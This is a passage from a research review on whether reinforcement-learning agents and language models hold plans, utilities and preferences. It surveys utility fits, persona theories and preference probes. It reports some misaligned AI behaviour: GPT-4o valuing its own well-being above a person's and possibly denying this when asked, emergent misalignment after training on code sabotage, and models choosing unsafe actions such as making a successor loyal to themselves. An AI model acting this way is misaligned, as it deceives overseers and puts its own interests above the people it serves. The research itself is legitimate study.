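An agent may also plan a route in advance. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no model of the game. For each square of the board, the researchers could use linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a plan. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

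Bush and colleagues then showed that the plan influences what the agent does. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the plan followed the long route. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

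It is less clear whether the agent assigns values to its plans. Bush and colleagues say that planning requires evaluating plans by their consequences, and they show examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and forms a longer one. These examples suggest evaluation, but a network might drop a blocked route without assigning a value to either route. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined an agent with the same design and also found that its plan affected its moves, but found no sign of several plans held at once or of a mechanism that chooses between plans by comparing their values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later found that many of the network's channels directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. A plan made of such tendencies could guide the agent without representing any route's value.

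Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they broke down the internal computation of Leela Chess Zero into simpler parts and found pathways that correspond to recognisable tactical ideas, several of which the network works through in parallel. A policy can evidently contain sophisticated reasoning about what to do, but neither that reasoning nor the label on the value head shows that the policy also contains a scale of value.

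### Critics in language-model training

Developers also often use a critic when they train a language model with PPO. This second network, similar in size to the language model, estimates the final score at every token from the prompt and the answer so far. If the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.70 after a key step in a mathematics solution, the prediction error for that step is +0.45, assuming later rewards count in full. Developers normally discard the critic when training ends, and users interact only with the policy. A developer could instead keep the critic and use it to search among possible answers, which would give it the same role as AlphaZero's value head.

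A critic takes a lot of memory and can be inaccurate. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its score $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

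The rest of the update is much like PPO's. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

In basic GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct answer is reinforced as a whole, including any false start. With an accurate critic, the false start would get a lower advantage. But GRPO does not depend on a learned estimate, which might be wrong in unfamiliar cases.

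The group mean and a critic's output for the prompt both estimate the same quantity, which in this example is the model's chance of solving the problem. With eight answers and a true chance of 25%, the mean will typically be off by about 0.15. But no network has to learn to predict that chance. The training software computes the mean, uses it for one update and discards it.

If a model was trained without a value head, any signal for expected success in its activations must have come from pretraining or from being useful for writing good answers. If the model shared layers with a critic during training, the critic's loss could have put the signal there directly. Researchers who find such a signal should therefore check how the model was trained before they conclude that the signal developed because it was useful to the model.

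## Whether a language model's choices fit one utility function

Neuroeconomists could look for value in monkeys' brains because the monkeys' choices between juices were orderly enough to assign each offer a number. Looking for value inside a language model requires choices that are orderly in the same way. Since 2025, researchers have given language models many thousands of forced choices and tried to fit a utility function to the answers. One function usually fits well when every question has the same form, but often fails when the form changes.

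### What a utility function requires

A chooser's preferences over a finite list of outcomes fit a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever the chooser ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

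Suppose a model would rather fund a library than a park, a park than a museum, and a museum than a library. No utility function fits these preferences, because the library's utility would have to be higher than itself. Philosophers also argue that such a chooser is easy to exploit, which they call the money pump argument. If the model starts with the museum, it pays a dollar to swap it for the park, another to swap the park for the library, and a third to swap the library for the museum, so it has lost three dollars and has the museum again.

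Completeness is harder to test, because a question that allows only "A" or "B" always gets an answer. One sign of incomplete preferences is that a small improvement to one option doesn't decide the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should take the first if it comes with an extra $100 a year, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference.

Gambles need a further condition, called independence. If a chooser prefers a horse to a kayak, it should also prefer a coin toss for a horse or nothing to a coin toss for a kayak or nothing, because the two tosses differ only in the horse and the kayak. With independence and a technical condition called continuity, the utility of a gamble $L$ is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

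$$U(L) = \sum_o p(o)\,U(o)$$

### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, against these conditions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility or that it had rarely compared.

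Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers used a random-utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and assumes that the model picks whichever outcome draws the higher number. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

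where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the answers.

Three outcomes are few enough to fit by hand. If every variance is one half, the denominator in the formula is 1. Suppose that a model chooses a fall in poverty over a new species 84% of the time, and a new species over a kayak 84% of the time. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, the utilities in each pair differ by 1, so we can set the three utilities to 1, 0 and −1. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 98% of the time, since $\Phi(2)$ is about 0.98. If it does, the three utilities fit its choices exactly.

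If the model instead chooses the fall in poverty over the kayak only 40% of the time, it has a cycle. That 40% corresponds to a gap of −0.25, while the other two answers imply a gap of +2. The least-squares compromise gives utilities of 0.25, 0 and −0.25, which match none of the answers well:

| Choice | Orderly model | Fit | Model with a cycle | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poverty over new species | 84% | 84% | 84% | 60% |
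| New species over kayak | 84% | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Fall in poverty over kayak | 98% | 98% | 40% | 69% |

Mazeika and colleagues tested how often each fitted utility function predicted the model's preference in pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Cycles became rarer, occurring in less than 1% of groups of three outcomes in the largest models, compared with a quarter if answers were random. Larger models also chose more decisively. The researchers take this as a sign of growing completeness, although under their definition a model that is indifferent between outcomes also has complete preferences.

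In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028, which is a gamble over several possible candidates. Agreement with the average is a real test, because fitting a utility scale to noisy choices does not guarantee it. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

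### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of the study concern how models trade one group of people against another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

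These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the fit. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the number of lives in country 1 that matches one life in country 2 is

$$N = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the curves gives a ratio of ten to one, and a gap of 0.35 gives two to one. A change in wording that moved one curve by 0.8 units of utility could therefore turn a mild two-to-one bias into a ten-to-one bias. The fit's accuracy score doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how well the fit predicts which option the model favours, not how strongly the model favours it.

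### Why some utility always fits

A good fit may also mean little if a fit is always possible. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance. The best policy for an agent that maximises average reward plus $\beta$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices is a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Now choose the reward to suit the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

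$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{r(s,b)/\beta}} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)} = \pi(a \mid s)$$

The policy is optimal for a reward that merely describes its behavior. The result extends to long sequences of actions, because the value of every future situation is $\beta \ln \sum_b e^{r(s,b)/\beta} = \beta \ln 1 = 0$. Language models choose tokens with a softmax, so every language model is optimal for some reward, including an untrained one with random weights. Even the chooser whose preferences cycle among library, park and museum is optimal for a reward that depends on which two options it was offered.

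Citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a related worry in *Incoherent Values?*: a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices is easy to find, and the real test is whether it extends to new ones. Mazeika and colleagues' fit passes the first test of this kind, because it must account for 124,750 pairs with only two numbers for each outcome, or 1,000 in all. A reward that could depend on the question would have a separate number for every pair and would predict nothing about pairs it was not fitted to.

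A utility function also fits the choices of newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with religions, animals, countries and policies as the outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

The fitted utilities are a compact summary of how these models answer this kind of question, but a general idea of what people like might predict many of the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities become more alike as models get larger, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. To be more than a summary, a fitted utility would have to predict choices in new settings or correspond to something inside the network that drives those choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that could predict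 the utilities from activations, but this alone doesn't show that a model uses that information when it chooses.

### When the format of the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the same kind of choice between lives but varied the set of answers it could give. They used 11 of the countries from the exchange-rate study and compared every pair in both orders, three times each. With four possible answers, all of which favoured one country at least slightly, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

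Their other experiments used five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, the models chose between two versions of a cover letter that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Switching between four-, five- and six-point rating scales significantly changed the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions. Asking a model to explain itself before answering significantly changed the ratings on three. In an opinion survey, reversing the order of the answer options often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

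Mazeika and colleagues had themselves found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put the question inside a long programming task. But none of these checks gave the model a new answer to choose.

They also respond to the objection that forced choices create preferences the model doesn't have. They argue that a model with no preference tends to answer "A" every time, or "B" every time, whatever order the options come in. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which the fit treats as indifference. Fits to averaged answers did predict held-out choices better. If they are right, forced choices can register indifference, so the forced format doesn't explain GPT-4o's ranking of countries and something else must.

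Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to answer that all lives are equal whenever it can, while a weaker bias appears when it can't. Alternatively, the ranking may come from the wording. A question about which state of the world is preferable could be read as a question about news, and a report of ten people saved may imply that ten people were in danger. Khan and colleagues' result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the exchange rates poorly predict how the model would answer if it were free to treat people equally. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than recomputing the exchange rates.

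Another check is to ask a model for the same number in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of someone's tastes and asked what that person would pay. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight X and $460 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $330, the traveller gains $100 from X and $130 from Y. So if the researchers ask how much Y's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the answer should be a $30 increase.

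The two methods' answers differed by more than sampling noise in 85% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 83% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most consistent of the six models. Even the best-fitting set of values left typical errors of 2% to 5% of the price for flights and 19% to 45% for hotels. But the methods gave clearly different answers about which offer was better in at most 12.5% of comparisons. The order of the options was much more stable than the size of the gaps between them, which is another reason to distrust exchange rates. The models were judging somebody else's tastes, however, and might be more or less consistent about their own choices.

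### What averaging can hide

Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do, has a drawback that Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and unfairness. They repeated all 21 comparisons at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, without letting it reason beforehand.

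In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the majority choice for every pair. Random choices would have fitted a ranking in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random. But only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets matching a ranking and 6 passing the stricter test.

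Reversing the order of the options produced a different ranking, or left no ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. Grok, for instance, ranked one violation of care at the top in one order and second from the bottom in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models showed a neat ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. For three of those four models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets.

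An invented example shows how averaging can do this. The figures are the chance of choosing the first option in each pair:

| Pair | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

When the options are presented in the first order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the order is reversed, so is each preference. The averaged choices rank A above B above C, a ranking the model doesn't follow in either order. Averaging is harmless if order effects occur only between options that the model values about equally, as Mazeika and colleagues suppose. Researchers can check this by fitting the choices from each order separately before combining them.

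In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) still found cycles when they held the wording and order fixed. They gave seven open models every pair from lists of 50 items. In one task, the model chooses which of two people a runaway car will hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

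Their statistical test relies on a stronger form of transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$, and both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, then

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

Any choice model that gives each item one utility and the same noise satisfies this rule, and the language models violated it more often than chance would explain. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows violations because it gives each outcome its own variance. If three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the third is very noisy, the first could be chosen over the second 84% of the time but over the third only 69%. Their formula is therefore compatible with breaking the stronger rule, but not with a cycle in majority choices like GPT-OSS's.

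Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model uses one of several consistent rankings each time it answers. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own scores and chance of being used. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the runaway-car task and on a factual question about which isotope decays more slowly.

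The factual tasks are a reason not to read too much into cycles, because muddled knowledge can evidently produce the same pattern as conflicting values. City populations have one true order, yet it took several rankings to explain the answers that four of the seven models gave about them. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. But a single ranking was enough to explain the answers of Gemma 4 31B, one of the newest models, on three of the four tasks, including the moral one.

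Choices about money can look even more consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports perfect transitivity scores of 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models, and 0.957 for the lowest scorer, Qwen 3 8B. The same models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a model chooses by a softmax over fixed utilities, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{u_A - u_B}$, so adding a third option should not change them. People violate this condition too, as Sripada's example of the job candidates showed.

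### Making one option better

The ladder tests in *Incoherent Values?* check whether preferences extend to outcomes outside the original list. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. In the project page's example, the original outcome is a person being happy for ten minutes. The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

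Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in a sensible order, which left 100 ladders. Each model answered about 420,000 questions, choosing between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. As the option on a ladder improves, a model should not become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. If a model chooses A over B, B over an improved version of A, and the improved version over the original, its preferences form a cycle.

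When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they chose between a step and one of the fixed alternatives, the likelihood of picking the higher steps never fell from one step to the next in only 59.5% of ladders. When the alternative was saving one alligator, for example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose the most intense happiness ever than the step below it.

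| Model | Ladders without a dip, reasoning off | Ladders without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning before answering helped most models, especially the smallest. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale, which contradicts Mazeika and colleagues.

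A ladder has six steps up, so a model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently, would complete only about 61% of ladders without a dip. A dip also doesn't always mean that the model's preferences form a cycle. If its chance of choosing the ladder option falls from 90% to 80%, it still prefers that option both times. The researchers say that most choices were close to all or nothing, which makes large dips more likely, but they don't report how many dips crossed 50%.

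On the other hand, a flat line passes the test, so a model that always picked the alligator, however happy the person, would score 100%. This may inflate the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were unusually flat. With reasoning on, they rose significantly with the steps in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure of all. The results by topic are also uncertain, because religion, the category where Opus did worst, contained only one ladder.

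The step number helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, so models respond to how good an option is. But they don't respond evenly enough for one scale to cover every comparison.

### From choices to behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles that models endorse with their choices in detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that this design did not test revealed preferences. An answer about a detailed dilemma is still an answer to a question. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their own method mainly measures stated preferences.

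In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Utilities estimated from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. This supports using utility functions to summarise behaviour within one kind of task, but suggests that asking models about their preferences is a poor way to learn those functions.

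Zhou and Ackerman went further and tested whether a preferred outcome would make a model work harder. After fitting each model's utilities, they asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which could not see the promised outcome, judged which text was better. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to make sure that quality could change at all:

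| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's text won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference in any model or task. The models could evidently write better when urged to, and they reacted when winning would pay for something harmful. Monkeys, by contrast, respond faster when they have chosen a juice they value more.

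The preferences may still affect what models do outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, though their performance on tasks mostly did not. A model might also treat the sponsor as fictional, and its training may have rewarded good writing regardless of the occasion. But we can't assume that a fitted utility for outcomes acts as an incentive, which is how people often understand the word "value".

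### Human choices by the same standard

People would fail several of these tests. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people can have intransitive preferences, and Maurice Allais had already found a common violation of independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance too.

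Language models share some of these habits. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts delayed money hyperbolically, as people do. This kind of discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. For example, if money $t$ months away is worth $1/(1 + 0.2t)$ of its face value, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,150 in a month, but $1,150 in 13 months is worth more than $1,000 in 12 months.

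People's choices, though, are more transitive than is often supposed. Ford and colleagues explain that violations occur mostly between options of nearly equal worth, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. Wasson and colleagues report that, under suitable models of noise, transitivity has also held up in animals' choices and human moral judgements. They add that people's moral choices, like language models', can reverse with framing and order. In Chawla and colleagues' data on the runaway car, fitting the human answers also took a mixture of rankings, but those answers came from many people, whereas each language model was a single system.

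Direct comparisons between people and models are mostly missing. Ajayi and colleagues did not give their ladders to people, and Ford and colleagues recommend testing people on their price questions before concluding that models are unusually inconsistent. Such a study would have to account for memory, because a person can recall an earlier answer and stick to it, while the models in these experiments typically answered each question with no record of the earlier ones.

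Neuroeconomics requires much less than one utility function for all occasions. In Kuwabara and colleagues' study, the mice's exchange rates changed from day to day, and the method required consistent choices only within a session. Many language models meet that standard when the format stays fixed. If Sripada is right, inconsistent choices across formats don't rule out a value signal. A researcher looking for one inside a model could therefore fit its choices separately in each format and check whether the same internal signal follows the fitted values as they change.

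## Whether pretrained models hold one set of preferences or many

Language models often answer as if they were switching between several preference rankings. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text by any of a vast number of people, who want different things. Post-training makes one character, the Assistant, the default, but the model can still play others. A value signal inside the model might therefore belong to one character, to all of them, or to the network that plays them.

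### What a predictor learns from many authors

In pretraining, it makes no difference who wrote a text or what they wanted. A recipe for roast lamb and a vegan's complaint about it count equally. If $k$ stands for a possible author, the best prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text})\,P(\text{next token} \mid k, \text{text})$$

The first factor is the probability that author $k$ wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that this author would write a given token next.

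Choices from such a mixture can form a cycle even if every author is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three equally large groups of authors have these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| 2 | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
| 3 | Cocoa | Tea | Coffee |

Two-thirds of these authors prefer tea to coffee, two-thirds prefer coffee to cocoa, and two-thirds prefer cocoa to tea. A model that predicted them accurately would make the same circular choices, which no utility function fits. But if the text showed that someone from group 1 was writing, the model would follow that group's ranking and the cycle would disappear.

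Some opinions are more common than others in the training text, so a researcher may well be able to fit a consistent ranking to a base model's choices. That ranking would summarise the preferences of many authors, and a different prompt could produce a different one.

### The persona view and its rivals

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers, into an account of chatbots. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. A novelist can write a murderer without wanting anyone dead. Similarly, it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant.

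The persona view explains emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to slip security flaws into code also begins to express a wish to harm people. On this view, the training examples are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and people who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, because doing as asked is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite a feature in GPT-4o that drives emergent misalignment and is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

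This leaves open whether anything besides the characters has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, each of which leads one to expect something different from a search for value:

| View | What has goals | What a search for value would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Preferences that change with the character |
| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Changing preferences, and a bias in which character appears |
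| Actor | A second human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The actor's preferences behind the Assistant's |
| Shoggoth (named after an alien monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | One set of preferences behind every character |

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model might. This is evidence against the shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues see little sign that models pursue goals of their own outside conversations.

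Another result is harder to explain if the Assistant's preferences affect only its own turns. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the user was speaking and the Assistant's preferences should not have mattered. Across 50 versions of the message, the post-trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant preferred, while its base model typically gave heads and tails roughly equal probability.

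Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question. They point out that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas, as it does in chess programs, so the persona view could become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. They did not notice this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### What each stage of training adds

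Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the coin test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each of ten harmless tasks was paired with each of ten harmful ones, giving 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin led to the harmless one, so a bias toward the word "heads" or toward the first task would cancel out.

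In base models of every size, the probability of the harmless outcome was close to 50%, although the largest Qwen base model leaned slightly towards harmless tasks. After post-training, most models favoured the harmless outcome, with a probability of 54% in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, and 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The bias generally grew with model size, but one small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way.

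The developers of OLMo, an open model, publish checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Nguyen could see when the bias appeared. In the chat version of OLMo 3.1, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It rose sharply during direct preference optimization, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse chat answers. A version trained for reasoning went through the same kinds of stages without developing the bias. Its comparisons were based on the quality of reasoning, not the assistant's conduct, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the method.

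The preference on the user's turn also changes with the Assistant's character. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had trained to give reckless financial or sporting advice. The training targeted only the assistant's replies to ordinary requests, but in Llama 3.1 8B it also biased the user's coin towards harmful tasks.

Nguyen offers two interpretations. The Assistant may still be a character whose influence has spread beyond its own dialogue, or post-training may have given preferences to the predictor itself. The coin test can't distinguish them. It is also limited evidence about base models' preferences, because an ideal predictor would give a fair coin even odds whatever it had learned about anyone's preferences. The result shows that a preference for harmlessness doesn't distort base models' predictions in this test, but the models may still represent preferences internally.

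Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how easily post-training can give one base model opposite opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on mixtures that ranged from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model sides with each group, its agreement with the first is

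$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

With supervised fine-tuning alone, the agreement of Llama 3.1 8B copies with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture of answers in the training data. The trained models were also more one-sided than that data. For instance, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might side with Democrats on 90% of questions. This effect appeared with every training method when the test questions were reworded training questions, but it was smaller when the model reasoned before answering. Post-training can therefore turn a mixture of authors into something closer to a single point of view.

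That point of view can be hard to undo, depending on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought the models back to roughly equal agreement, but direct preference optimization on the same mixture left them close to where they started. Two models with the same developer, base and final training data could therefore have different preferences because of an earlier training stage.

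The choice of pretraining text also has lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe action and a tempting unsafe one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents in which AIs behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered this to 9%, while adding documents in which AIs behave badly raised it to 51%.

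The benefit of the good examples lasted through identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, even the model trained on the harmful examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

These results are compatible with Nguyen's fair coins. Tice and colleagues asked what an AI assistant would do, so their base models may have learned what to expect from that character without acquiring any preference that applies when someone else is speaking.

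### A vector that predicts and changes choices

The most detailed search for preferences inside a language model is by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They looked for an evaluative representation of how good each task is to the model in its current role. Such a representation should predict and affect the model's choices, and change when its preferences change.

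The researchers used 6,000 tasks, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They gave the model two tasks at a time, and it had to pick one and do it. They fitted a utility to each task in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of a prompt containing one task. They call the probe's list of weights the preference vector.

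| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe could do fairly well just by recognising a task's topic, such as mathematics, which the model prefers. For comparison, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a separate network that only encodes the meaning of text. This second probe did worse for both models, and the gap widened on unfamiliar topics.

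A stricter test kept the task the same and changed the preference. For example, when a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's readings for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices. In another test, the researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about what the person loved or hated. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's reading shifted more for the task that matched the changed sentence than for any of the other 49 tasks.

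To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. At the strongest setting, about 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma chose the first of these tasks about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked even when one task was harmful and the other was not. Steering only one task had a weaker effect, and for pairs of harmless tasks it mostly worked by making a task less attractive. They chose the displayed range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the range they chose.

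Steering worked best in layers 17 to 26, while Gemma was processing the words of the tasks. The researchers also took the activations at the marker that ends the user's message in one prompt and copied them into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases and worked mainly in layers 28 to 34. Gemma may therefore evaluate the tasks as it reads them and then collect the result at the end of the message, although the researchers call this evidence tentative.

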